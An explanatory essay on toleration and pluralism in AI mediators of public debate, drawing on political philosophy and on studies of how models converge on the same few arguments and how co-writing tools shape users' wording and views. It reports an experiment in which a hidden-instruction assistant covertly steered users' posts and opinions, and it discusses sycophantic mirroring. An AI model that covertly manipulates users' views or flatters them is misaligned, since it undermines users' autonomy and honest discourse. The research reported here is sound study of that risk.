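# Pluralism and tolerance of diverse opinions in AI systems that mediate public discussion

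## What tolerance and pluralism ask of an AI mediator

An AI mediator is an AI system that stands between people in public discussion by answering their questions, rewording or drafting what they write, summarising what they submit, or ranking what they see. Most such systems run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. One model can serve millions of people whose political and moral beliefs conflict, so its design bears on toleration and pluralism, two older subjects in political philosophy. Toleration means putting up with a belief or practice one judges wrong, because there are stronger reasons not to suppress it. Pluralism is the lasting presence of many conflicting beliefs in one society.

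One example is the British dispute over the Representation of the People Bill, which would give 16- and 17-year-olds the vote in all UK elections. The House of Lords was still debating it in committee on 24 November 2026, according to *Overseas voting debated in the House of Lords* (2026), a news item from BOVF, which represents British voters abroad. The government argues in the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026) that today's decisions will affect young people for their whole lives and that early voters form a lasting habit. The Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026), a campaign group's paper, adds that in Austria, Scotland and Germany, people who gained the vote at 16 or 17 were more likely to vote in their twenties than people who first voted at 18. Critics doubt that 16-year-olds are mature or informed enough, as Trippass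 (2026) reports in *Voters at 16*, a student newspaper article. Llewelyn (2026), in *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age*, reports the blunter charge that ministers are "gerrymandering the franchise". Peers' amendments to the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) include one to keep the voting age at 18, which is also the minimum age for standing for the Commons, and one to try 17.

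AI systems may now be used at almost any point in this debate. A sixth-former asks a chatbot whether the bill is a good idea. A retired teacher has a chatbot draft a letter to her MP, or soften one she has already written. Officials use AI to summarise thousands of consultation responses, a citizens' panel uses it to draft a statement that everyone could sign, and a platform uses it to decide which posts to show first. The designers' choices determine which argument comes first in the chatbot's answer, whether the word "gerrymandering" stays in the softened letter, and whether the summary mentions the few people who would prefer 17.

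### Objection, acceptance, rejection

Rainer Forst's *Toleration and Democracy* (2014) divides toleration into three components. The objection component is a judgement that a belief or practice is false or bad. The acceptance component consists of reasons for putting up with it anyway, which outweigh the objection without cancelling it. The rejection component consists of reasons that set the limits of toleration. Suppose a man thinks 16-year-olds are too easily led to be given the vote, and his neighbour campaigns for a bill that would give it to them. He objects to her campaign but accepts it because she has as much right to press her case as he has to press his. He would reject her forging signatures on a petition.

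Take away the objection and what remains is indifference or affirmation. Someone who does not care about the voting age tolerates nobody on the subject, and neither does someone who has come round to the other side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, an entry that Forst also wrote, adds two conditions. Toleration has to be voluntary, so a person who merely endures what he cannot stop is not tolerant, though a powerless minority can be, if it would not suppress its opponents even given the chance. And the objection must meet a minimum standard of reason. A racist who holds back from acting on his racism has not thereby acquired a virtue; he ought to give up the racism. (The limits of toleration bring a well-known paradox, since any line against the intolerant can itself look intolerant.)

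An AI mediator can most easily calm a quarrel by weakening the objection, for example with a summary in which everyone turns out to "care about young people". The man and his neighbour may then get on better, but not because he has become more tolerant of her view. A mediator that supported toleration would leave his objection as strong as his reasons make it. It would work instead on acceptance, by explaining why a sensible person might hold her view and why she is entitled to argue for it.

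### Permission from above, respect between equals

Forst contrasts two conceptions of toleration that still compete in modern democracies. Under the permission conception, an authority allows a minority to live by its convictions on terms that the authority alone sets and can revoke. His example is the Edict of Nantes of 1598, in which the French crown permitted Protestants to live in the kingdom without harassment. They gained security but had to accept obedience and second-class standing in return, which is why Goethe could write that to tolerate means to insult. Under the respect conception, citizens tolerate one another, and the rules they share must be equally acceptable to all of them.

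A company that runs a widely used model is more like the king than the citizen, because it decides what the model will discuss and in what tone, and can change these rules overnight. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, points out that users often do not know the rules and that the model cannot question them, so if developers ban a word, the chatbot can neither use it nor contest the ban. The comparison with the king is imperfect because a dissatisfied user can switch to a competitor far more easily than a Huguenot could leave France. Switching helps less, however, if the competitors' models handle the topic the same way.

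The model itself probably cannot practise the other kind of toleration, because respect between equals needs two parties with equal standing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that conversational systems are not "as of yet" citizens or moral agents, so they have no right to free speech and people have no duty to tolerate the opinions they appear to hold. Almotahari (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. He argues that respect demands reciprocity, so if language models truly respected the people they converse with, people would owe them respect in return. He holds that people do not. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel caution, however, that where chatbots are everywhere, habitual rudeness to them might erode people's manners towards each other, which could justify giving chatbots some "as-if" rights.

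A company can hold its own rules to the standard of respect. Forst offers two criteria. Reciprocity means nobody may claim what they refuse to others, or assume that others share their values. Generality means everyone affected must be able to share the reasons for a rule. Under reciprocity, an assistant that writes a forceful leaflet for lowering the voting age to 16 would also write an equally forceful one against it. A refusal would need grounds that both camps could accept, and the staff's distaste would not be enough. The company would still hold the power, so an element of permission would remain, but users could at least ask for a justification in terms they share.

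### Whose tolerance?

All this assumes that something in the model objects, which Monti doubts. He reviews research in which the values in a model's output shift with the language of the prompt, the context and later training. He sides with those who describe a model as a superposition of cultural perspectives, any of which the right context can bring out. If he is right, a model's even-handed answer is not an act of tolerance by Forst's definition, because nobody in the exchange has overcome an objection. People at the company do have objections, and the power to act on them. Even if the model has none, answers that steadily favour one side of the voting-age debate have the same effect as an objection.

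A system can treat its users' views fairly without helping those users tolerate one another. A chatbot that told both supporters and opponents of the bill that they were right would treat the two camps identically but leave each less prepared to engage with the other. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues more generally that pluralism is a condition on the interaction, which no range of outputs can guarantee. When a user states a contested value, the system should not simply mirror it back. If the system takes a different position, it should be able to keep to it under pressure, and if it gives way, the user should be able to tell whether it was persuaded by a reason or merely appeasing them.

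### Why disagreement might be worth keeping

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known reasons for hearing dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). A silenced opinion may be true, and whoever silences it assumes their own infallibility. It may be mostly wrong but still contain some truth that the prevailing view lacks. Even when the prevailing view is entirely true, people who never hear it challenged come to hold it as a prejudice and lose their understanding of what it means. Mill also thought people have to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, which is a problem for an AI mediator. A chatbot may list the arguments for keeping the voting age at 18 very well, but on Mill's view a supporter of lowering it would still need to hear them from an opponent.

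Mill expected the number of disputed questions to shrink as knowledge grew, but the American philosopher John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), expected disagreement about values to persist. Evidence conflicts, people weigh it differently, moral concepts have vague boundaries, and people judge from different life experiences. Free people who reason well will therefore go on disagreeing, a condition Rawls called reasonable pluralism. He thought citizens could disagree about religion and the good life while sharing an "overlapping consensus" on basic principles of justice, which each could endorse from within their own outlook. If he was right, sudden agreement on a contested value among the users of one AI system needs an explanation.

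Jürgen Habermas put more weight on the exchange of reasons. His central distinction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains, is between strategic action, in which people use words to influence others towards their own ends, and communicative action, in which a speaker implicitly guarantees that there are good reasons for what they say and the hearer is free to answer yes or no. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list the four presuppositions of his ideal discussion: nobody who could make a relevant contribution is excluded, everyone has an equal voice, everyone is free to speak honestly, and nobody is coerced. Monti quotes his formula that a norm is valid only if it could "meet with the approval of all" who take part in such a discussion. Habermas also required that the discussion actually take place, rather than one person working out what everybody would accept.

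Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, thinks that Rawls and Habermas were both trying to escape from politics. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, Mouffe (2000) argues that each sets aside an area where conflict over values is supposed to stop. Rawls separates public questions of justice from private outlooks, and Habermas separates universal morality from ideas of the good life. Mouffe argues that neither separation holds. She takes her evidence from their own exchange, in which Habermas showed that Rawls's idea of the "reasonable" brings in disputed philosophy, and Rawls showed that Habermas's supposedly pure procedure brings in substantive values. In her view, every consensus leaves somebody out. The voting age dispute supports her, because it is about who belongs among the equals. One amendment to the bill would require a referendum on the change and leave ministers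 to propose, for Parliament's approval, who may vote in it. No neutral procedure could settle that question first. A consultation on votes at 16 has the same difficulty when it decides whether to count the views of 15-year-olds.

Mouffe's alternative is agonism, the view that lasting political conflict is legitimate and needs a civil form. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, a first-person essay, she distinguishes an enemy, whom one tries to destroy, from an adversary, whose ideas one fights without questioning their right to defend them. Adversaries still share a "conflictual consensus" about the basis of pluralist democracy, and those who reject it are excluded from the contest. She disagrees with Rawls and Habermas partly over how to describe that boundary. She wants people to admit that it is a political decision rather than present it as a requirement of reason.

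### Two designs

Suppose officials want an AI system to handle the consultation on the bill. A designer who follows Habermas would have it ask each side for its reasons, put each side's challenges to the other, and look for a position that everyone could accept after considering those reasons and challenges. The Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for divided groups, takes its name from this ideal, but it uses a second model to predict which draft people will endorse, which falls short of people actually endorsing a draft for a reason. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by the scholar Volpe that Habermas never wanted deliberation steered towards consensus as its goal. That reading is disputable, since Habermas called reaching understanding the inherent goal of speech, and his critics have long complained that he conflated understanding with agreement.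 His demand for a real discussion is harder to dismiss. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of users and "do not hold perspectives of their own". Even if such agents represent people faithfully, the people themselves have not had the discussion that Habermas requires.

A designer who follows Mouffe would present each camp's position separately in the summary, in that camp's own strongest words, and would let participants challenge the summary. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) connects her work to "contestability by design", an approach that builds human intervention into the development of AI, and to the image of an "Agonistic Arena" as a guide for designers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat civility as a central virtue for AI in public debate, though they concede that conventions of civil speech vary and do not always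 express real respect. *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024) tested a model that helped people reword comments on divisive issues. The model rated dialectical comments as constructive significantly more often than people did, and several participants who rejected or edited its suggestions disliked the formal, moderate language. A rewording tool of this kind favors Habermas's approach over Mouffe's, probably without anyone intending it.

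*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) takes up an idea from deliberative theory that lies between the two. In meta-consensus, people still disagree about what to do but come to share an understanding of why they disagree. The two camps on the bill, for instance, might keep their positions but agree that they differ over whether a vote is mainly a protection for those whom laws affect or a responsibility that requires judgement.

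### How a model learns what people prefer

A language model is first trained to predict text. Training runs it over an enormous body of writing and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to each word or fragment that actually came next. The resulting model could continue a pamphlet for either side of the voting-age debate. Preference training then narrows what it produces. Human raters compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much a person would like a given text. In the standard version, the reward model gives responses A and B scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. The developers then adjust the language model towards high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original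 model. Some developers have another AI model do the rating from written principles. For mathematics and code, developers can also reward answers that a computer can check, but *The Deliberative Deficit* notes that this technique does not work for questions with several defensible answers, so the training signal on the voting age has to come from somebody's preferences or principles.

Training on ratings can nearly erase a minority's preference. Suppose 60 of every 100 raters prefer an answer that opens with the case for the bill, and 40 prefer one that opens with the doubts about maturity. The gap in score is then about 0.4. Training that simply maximised the score would produce the first answer every time. The usual penalty softens this by multiplying each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. With $\beta$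 at 0.1, two answers that started out equally likely end up at about 98 to 2. Real training seldom reaches this optimum, and developers choose different settings, but training still shifts towards the majority's preferred answer.

A shared mediator can connect people because they all use it. It can explain the worry about maturity in terms that a supporter of the bill recognises, and show an opponent the turnout figures from Austria. If their views then grow more alike, it is because they were given reasons to change their minds. Something similar may have happened without AI in Scotland, where the Electoral Reform Society reports that adults went from two-thirds against votes at 16 to 60% in favour once they could see the reform at work. But the same system can also give both sides the same few arguments in the same even tone, which makes their letters more alike without changing their reasons.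 Monti fears a deeper version of this, in which models, controlled by whoever builds them, gradually reshape the vocabulary people use to work out what they want. The co-writing experiment found no such loss of variety in its participants' comments. Its tentative explanation was that participants had to write down their own opinion before the model could change it.

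## Why different models produce the same few arguments

Argument collapse is the tendency of different language models to make the same few arguments on a contested question. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) documented it in *Argument Collapse* by putting published debates to models from five competing companies. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models typically answered that people should maintain the hygiene that prevents disease but stop anxiously pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine people who wrote for the original debate argued this. Others argued that the country should enforce hand-washing better because it saves lives, that standards of cleanliness differ between cultures, or that purification rituals are a search for the sacred.

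Training methods largely explain why one model repeats itself, but they explain why competing models give the same answer only if those models also learned from similar material.

### How training narrows the range

In their review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that learning to predict text favours likely continuations and smooths over outliers, and that the training text over-represents dominant languages, cultures and ideologies. The point about training text is easier to accept than the point about prediction, because a model that learned the exact frequency of every argument and drew from them at random would still use an argument found in 2% of the relevant texts in 2% of its answers. In practice, rare arguments appear less often than that, because the model has few examples to learn from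 and because chatbots often discard the least likely words before choosing the next one.

Much of the variety in a model's answers is lost after the prediction stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures this loss in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish a copy of the model from each stage of training. The study generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how far they differed in meaning. The first stage after prediction is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, fine-tuning removed 62% of the original variety, and preference training removed another 4 points. In the version that answers directly, which learned from a broader set of examples, fine-tuning removed 38% and preference training 23 points. Both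 versions kept little more than a third of their original variety.

The reasoning version lost even more, 78%, on a set of prompts about contested topics. A casual reader might not notice, because the answers became more alike in meaning while their vocabulary stayed as varied as before or became more so. An untrained model's answers differ partly because many of them are wrong, so losing some of that variety does no harm. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. They couldn't do the same for the contested topics because those have no answer key.

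*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can produce text that is either less or more varied than the human text they are meant to match, depending on the model and the data. The choice of training examples therefore matters as much as the fine-tuning method.

Preference training also pushes models toward the same arguments, because people who rate answers tend to like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They tested for it with 6,874 pairs of responses from a public dataset, where both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had been rated equally correct. They measured how typical each response was by the probability that a base model, one trained only to predict text, gave to its words. Raters found the more typical response more helpful. Two equally correct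 responses can still differ in quality, so part of this preference may be a reasonable liking for clear writing.

A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Let $\alpha$ be the extra reward that raters give to typical text, and $\beta$, as before, the strength of the penalty in preference training. Zhang and colleagues show that an ideally trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to

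$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's probability for the answer and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real merit. Whenever $\alpha$ is above zero, the exponent $\gamma$ is above 1 and exaggerates the differences that were already there. Suppose that a base model, asked for the best reason to lower the voting age, says in 50% of its answers that today's decisions will affect young people for life, in 30% that early voting forms a habit, and in 20% that Austria's experience is encouraging. Suppose too that all three answers are equally good. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 3 and the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. Nobody has to dislike the Austrian argument for this to happen. A shared taste for the familiar breaks the tie.

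Reward models may have other problems breaking ties. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred responses to open-ended requests. The reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less closely when the responses were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed. Contested questions are likely to produce both situations.

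All this pushes a model towards whatever its base version already favoured. If rival companies train their base models on much the same web pages, their finished models will favour the same things. Models may also learn from each other's output. Karouzos and colleagues report that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 imitated about 2.3 million pieces of reasoning by two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and that the direct version went on to learn from examples that included the output of several of OpenAI's GPT models. A few thousand examples can be enough to affect what a model writes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's tendency to write about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that commercial models may resemble each other because of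 shared data pipelines or contamination by machine-written text, but the companies do not publish enough detail for anyone to check.

### Measuring argument collapse

Kim and colleagues collected 1,039 short human-written essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a New York Times series that ended in 2018, and 448 longer replies from 61 *Boston Review* forums. They left out questions whose answers change quickly with the news. They then had models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax families write 23,381 essays using three kinds of prompt. The first contained only the debate question. The second asked for a set of essays that differed from one another as widely as possible. The third gave a human contributor's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and asked the model to write the essay from that person's perspective.

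Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, reduced each essay to one main argument and a list of sub-arguments, which are the claims, evidence and qualifications that support it. It then labelled each pair of arguments within a debate as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. An argument counts as unique if no other argument in its group is equivalent to it or strongly overlaps with it.

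A large group offers more chances of a match than a small one, so the researchers compare groups at the same sample size. For a group of $n$ arguments, in which argument $i$ has $d_i$ matches, the unique rate at sample size $m$ is

$$U_m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\binom{n-1-d_i}{m-1}\Big/\binom{n-1}{m-1}\right].$$

The ratio in square brackets is the probability that, if argument $i$ is in the sample, none of the other $m-1$ arguments matches it. Suppose there are five arguments, of which three match one another and two have no matches. A sample of 5 includes every argument, so the three matching arguments each score 0, the other two each score 1, and the rate is 2/5, or 0.4. In a sample of 3, a matching argument appears without either of its matches only if the other two arguments in the sample are the two unmatched ones. That is one of six possible pairs, so each matching argument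 scores 1/6 and the rate is (3 × 1/6 + 2)/5, or 0.5. The smaller sample makes the same five arguments look more varied, so the sample size has to be fixed.

When the models received only the question, each answered each *New York Times* debate as many times as there had been human contributors, and each *Boston Review* forum five times. The researchers then picked one representative main argument per model and compared these five with the individual human writers' arguments. To compare sub-arguments, they used 16 *New York Times* debates in which at least three people and all five models had made the same main argument, so that any difference would lie in how they supported it.

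| Share of arguments that are unique | Human writers | Models given only the question |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Sub-arguments, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Sub-arguments, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

In the New York Times debates, 77% of the models' arguments substantially overlapped with something a human contributor had written. The models hedged more than people did. In debates with a clear yes and no side, 63.4% of the models' essays took a strong stance, compared with 76.1% of human essays. The models also leaned slightly towards yes, supporting the proposition in 56.1% of their essays, compared with 49.7% for people. These stance figures are less reliable than the others because the researchers checked the labels on only 20 essays and agreed with 70% of them.

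People tended to support their arguments with a case or a specific remedy, such as Hurricane Sandy or bicycle lanes physically separated from cars. The models more often wrote that "research indicates" something, or recommended a general principle such as independence for crime laboratories. Their essays also moved from a supporting paragraph straight to a proposal more than twice as often as people's did. General principles are less useful to someone trying to understand an opponent, because they reveal little about what the opponent has experienced.

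### Asking for variety

Models may repeat the same few arguments partly because prompts don't ask for variety. When prompts requested varied essays, the share of unique main arguments within each model's own set of essays rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, compared with 61.9% for human writers. But a typical model recovered only 50 to 55% of the distinct main arguments that people had made, and between 40% and 52% of the main arguments it produced matched nothing any human contributor had said.

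A debate about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington illustrates what the models missed. When given only the question, all five produced the argument that tech talent modernises government services but threatens democratic accountability, each in a sentence beginning with "While". When asked for variety, all five added the argument that tech workers moving into government are a necessary corrective, which no contributor had made. None produced the view of the contributor who distrusted the industry's lobbying for more skilled-worker visas, or of the one who thought the industry's lack of demographic diversity would leave it blind to some citizens' needs.

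Using several models together recovers more of the human arguments, but it misses more of the rare ones than the common ones. The five models combined recovered 73.9% of the human main arguments, including 98.1% of those that several contributors had made and 67.8% of those that only one had made. Minority views in a public debate are much like arguments that only one contributor makes, so a mediator that consulted all five models would still be most likely to miss these views, which are already the easiest to overlook.

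Asking the model to write as a particular person did not solve the problem either. When one model wrote in turn from the perspectives of different contributors who shared a main argument, 18.4% of its sub-arguments were unique, less than half the human rate. A description of each person and their conclusion was not enough for the model to reconstruct their reasons. Any system that speaks on people's behalf from a short profile may misrepresent their reasons in the same way.

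### What evaluators reward

Preference training would make argument collapse worse if the systems that score answers gave higher scores to common arguments. Kim and colleagues tested six such systems: two reward models trained on human preferences, a reward model for creative writing, and three procedures that use a language model as a judge. In 102 debates, they compared essays whose main argument was shared by someone else in the same group with essays whose main argument was unique. All six favoured the shared arguments, in 59% to 75% of debates, and eleven of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant.

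Common arguments may be common because they are good. One judging procedure, which scored essays on 15 dimensions of argument quality, also favoured shared arguments, though by less than most of the others. The experiment cannot separate the effect of an argument's quality from the effect of its familiarity. A second comparison held the argument constant by pairing human and model essays that made the same main argument. Both general reward models favoured the model's essay in every debate, while the creative-writing reward model showed no clear preference. This is unsurprising, since developers train models to score well with evaluators of this kind, but it suggests that training on such scores would do little to make a system write more like the human contributors.

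Training can make a model's writing more predictable without making the model much more likely to favour predictable writing as a judge. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested two small open model families at each stage of training, both as writers and as judges of short stories. Later training made the stories 7 to 9% less surprising per word fragment in one family and 24 to 25% in the other, as measured by a base model from a different family. When the same models judged which story was better, they barely shifted towards predictable writing, and the data rule out a shift of more than about five percentage points. The study used small models and short stories rather than political essays, but its results suggest that the bias is more likely to come from the human ratings behind reward models than from later training changing how a model judges writing.

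### How far to trust the figures

Editors invited the human contributors, presumably in part for their differing views, rather than sampling the public. If a thousand ordinary readers had answered the cleanliness question, many would surely have repeated one another. The 65.3% figure therefore probably overstates how varied public opinion is, though nobody has measured by how much.

Two results hold despite this objection. The 3.4% does not depend on the human essays, so five companies' models still nearly always gave an answer that at least one of the others also gave. The comparison of sub-arguments covers only debates in which several contributors made the same main argument, so the editors had evidently not secured a different position from everyone. In those debates, people still supported the shared argument in far more varied ways than the models did. The editors may have chosen contributors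 with different expertise, which would account for some of the gap, but most of it remained when the third kind of prompt gave the models the contributors' biographies.

A more serious limitation of the headline figure is that it counts only one representative argument per model. If a model made one argument in six of its ten answers and something else in the other four, only the first would count. The 3.4% therefore describes the models' typical answers, while the 65.3% describes individual people. The 3.4% is the right figure for what most users will see if they ask once, but it understates the range of arguments the models produce over many attempts.

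A language model judged which arguments overlapped, and it came from the same family as one of the five models whose arguments it judged. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments by hand, and the judge agreed with each of them 93% of the time on whether a pair substantially overlapped, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. They did not report the same check for pairs of sub-arguments. The judge might also see overlap too readily in the models' general phrasing, while two people making the same point with different specific examples would look different. Counting only equivalent sub-arguments as matches raises the unique rates to 94.9% for people and 60.6% for models. The gap of about 30 points hardly changes, but both rates rise so much that the models' 9.1% should not be quoted as a fixed property.

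Finally, the models may have seen the old debates in training. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on six *Boston Review* forums from May 2025 to February 2026, each too recent for at least one of the models to have learned from. In these forums, 84.0% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'. The models' arguments still converged, though clearly less than on the older debates, and six forums are too few to say why.

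### The Artificial Hivemind

An earlier paper by Jiang and colleagues, *Artificial Hivemind*, examined how similarly models respond to everyday requests. The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity between responses, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to the same request averaged above 0.8. Responses from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, built on different continents, both began a description of phone cases with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

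Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a good baseline. The original study compared its scores with those for responses to unrelated requests, which are about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and these scored about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in the original study. An effect remains, but it is much smaller than the first comparison implied.

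They also dispute the study's best-known example, in which models asked for a metaphor about time seemed to produce only two, a river and a weaver. In the original data, the river appears in 90% of responses and weaving in about 3%, and many rarer images also appear. The responses show little variety, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models are narrower than people are. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers from paid online workers but gave up because most submissions appeared to be machine-written.

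Kim and colleagues did have human answers, which makes their study the better evidence on public argument. The two lines of work agree on one practical point. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request, for instance by asking for something unexpected, reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Prompts can evidently spread a model's answers out, but they are less good at supplying ideas it was not going to have. (Methods that go further, such as retraining on the preferences of more varied raters, belong with the remedies.)

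### Chatbots compared with web search

For someone looking into a public issue, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared the two by asking 27 AI systems about 155 topics, with 200 differently worded prompts for each. The topics ranged from nuclear weapons and free speech to historical events in 12 countries. Software split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. If $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$, the diversity score is

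$$D=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

which can be read as the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. Four claims that each make up a quarter of the total score 4. If one of them takes up 70% and the others 10% each, the score falls to about 2.6.

Scores rose over the roughly three years of releases that the study covers in every model family except Qwen, and GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 made the largest gains in a single generation. But GPT-5, the most varied system, scored 2,621, while the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, making search 18.7% more varied. ScholarPeer's September 2026 news report *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* said that the best system trails search by nearly 19%, but the shortfall is about 16% when measured from the search score. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results were a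 less complete sample than the models' answers. Hardly anyone reads 40 web pages on a topic or asks a chatbot about it in 200 ways, so the figures describe what is available to a population of users rather than what any one of them sees.

Models can make more varied claims and still converge on the same few arguments. A system can mention more facts about nuclear weapons than its predecessor and still reach the same balanced conclusion as competing systems. Kim and colleagues tested models newer than any in this comparison, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that they still converged on their main arguments.

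Within the same families, larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more. Letting a model read web pages before answering made its claims more varied, raising the average score from about 940 to about 1,600. The benefit was greatest for the United States and a few other countries on which the search results were varied. For five of the eight countries where Wright and colleagues could compare Wikipedia editions, the models' claims reflected the English version more than the local one. The gain from web access depends on how varied the pages are, and Wright and colleagues warn that it could vanish if language models write more and more of them.

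## What happens to people's writing and opinions

When different models offer the same few arguments, their users may become more alike in their wording, arguments, or beliefs. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a retired teacher who has a chatbot polish her letter about the voting age may end up sounding more like other letter-writers without changing her opinion.

### Wording

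The most detailed evidence on wording comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with 1,501 British adults. For each of three political proposals, participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred them to their own in 63% of cases. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes of the text and its writer, without knowing which ones involved AI.

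On 22 of the 29 attributes, ratings varied less among the AI-assisted paragraphs than among the ones people wrote alone, partly because the models changed weak writing the most. Confidence ratings rose about 18 points on a 100-point scale for writers who had seemed unconfident, but fewer than 3 for those who had already seemed confident. All three models pushed nearly every attribute in the same direction, so switching between them would not have helped much. In a follow-up, warning writers about these effects did not reliably change how often they edited or preferred the AI paragraph.

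Readers thought the AI-assisted writers were better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers, so this levelling could win a fairer hearing for a letter that officials might have dismissed for its grammar. But readers also rated these writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme, and the writers themselves as 3.7 points less angry. Most writers said they did not want AI to make their political stances seem more extreme.

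### Arguments

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to post in a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds had a GPT-3 writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a matching effect in the other direction. Each assistant moved the average opinion in the posts by about half a standard deviation, a large effect. Haste explains only some of this effect, because a clear gap remained among people who spent four to six minutes on their posts.

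Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, later sorted the text from 1,291 of these sessions into 20 topics, such as mental health. The more suggestions a writer saw on a topic, the more of the finished post tended to be about that topic, even excluding text accepted from the assistant. Part of this link probably arose because the assistant was continuing what people had already begun to write. But Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 new participants while replaying their writing sessions, and these accounts show suggestions displacing people's own ideas. One participant already agreed with the assistant that social media does harm, but its suggestions changed her argument for that view. She said, "I probably would've given a different reason".

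People who form their own view first may be less affected by this. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Participants also wrote first in the earlier experiment on rewording comments, which found no loss of variety.

### Beliefs

Jakesch and colleagues found that each assistant shifted people's opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations, less than half its effect on their posts. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Most people did not notice that the suggestions were one-sided. The researchers had not measured opinions beforehand, so they could compare groups but not track how individuals changed.

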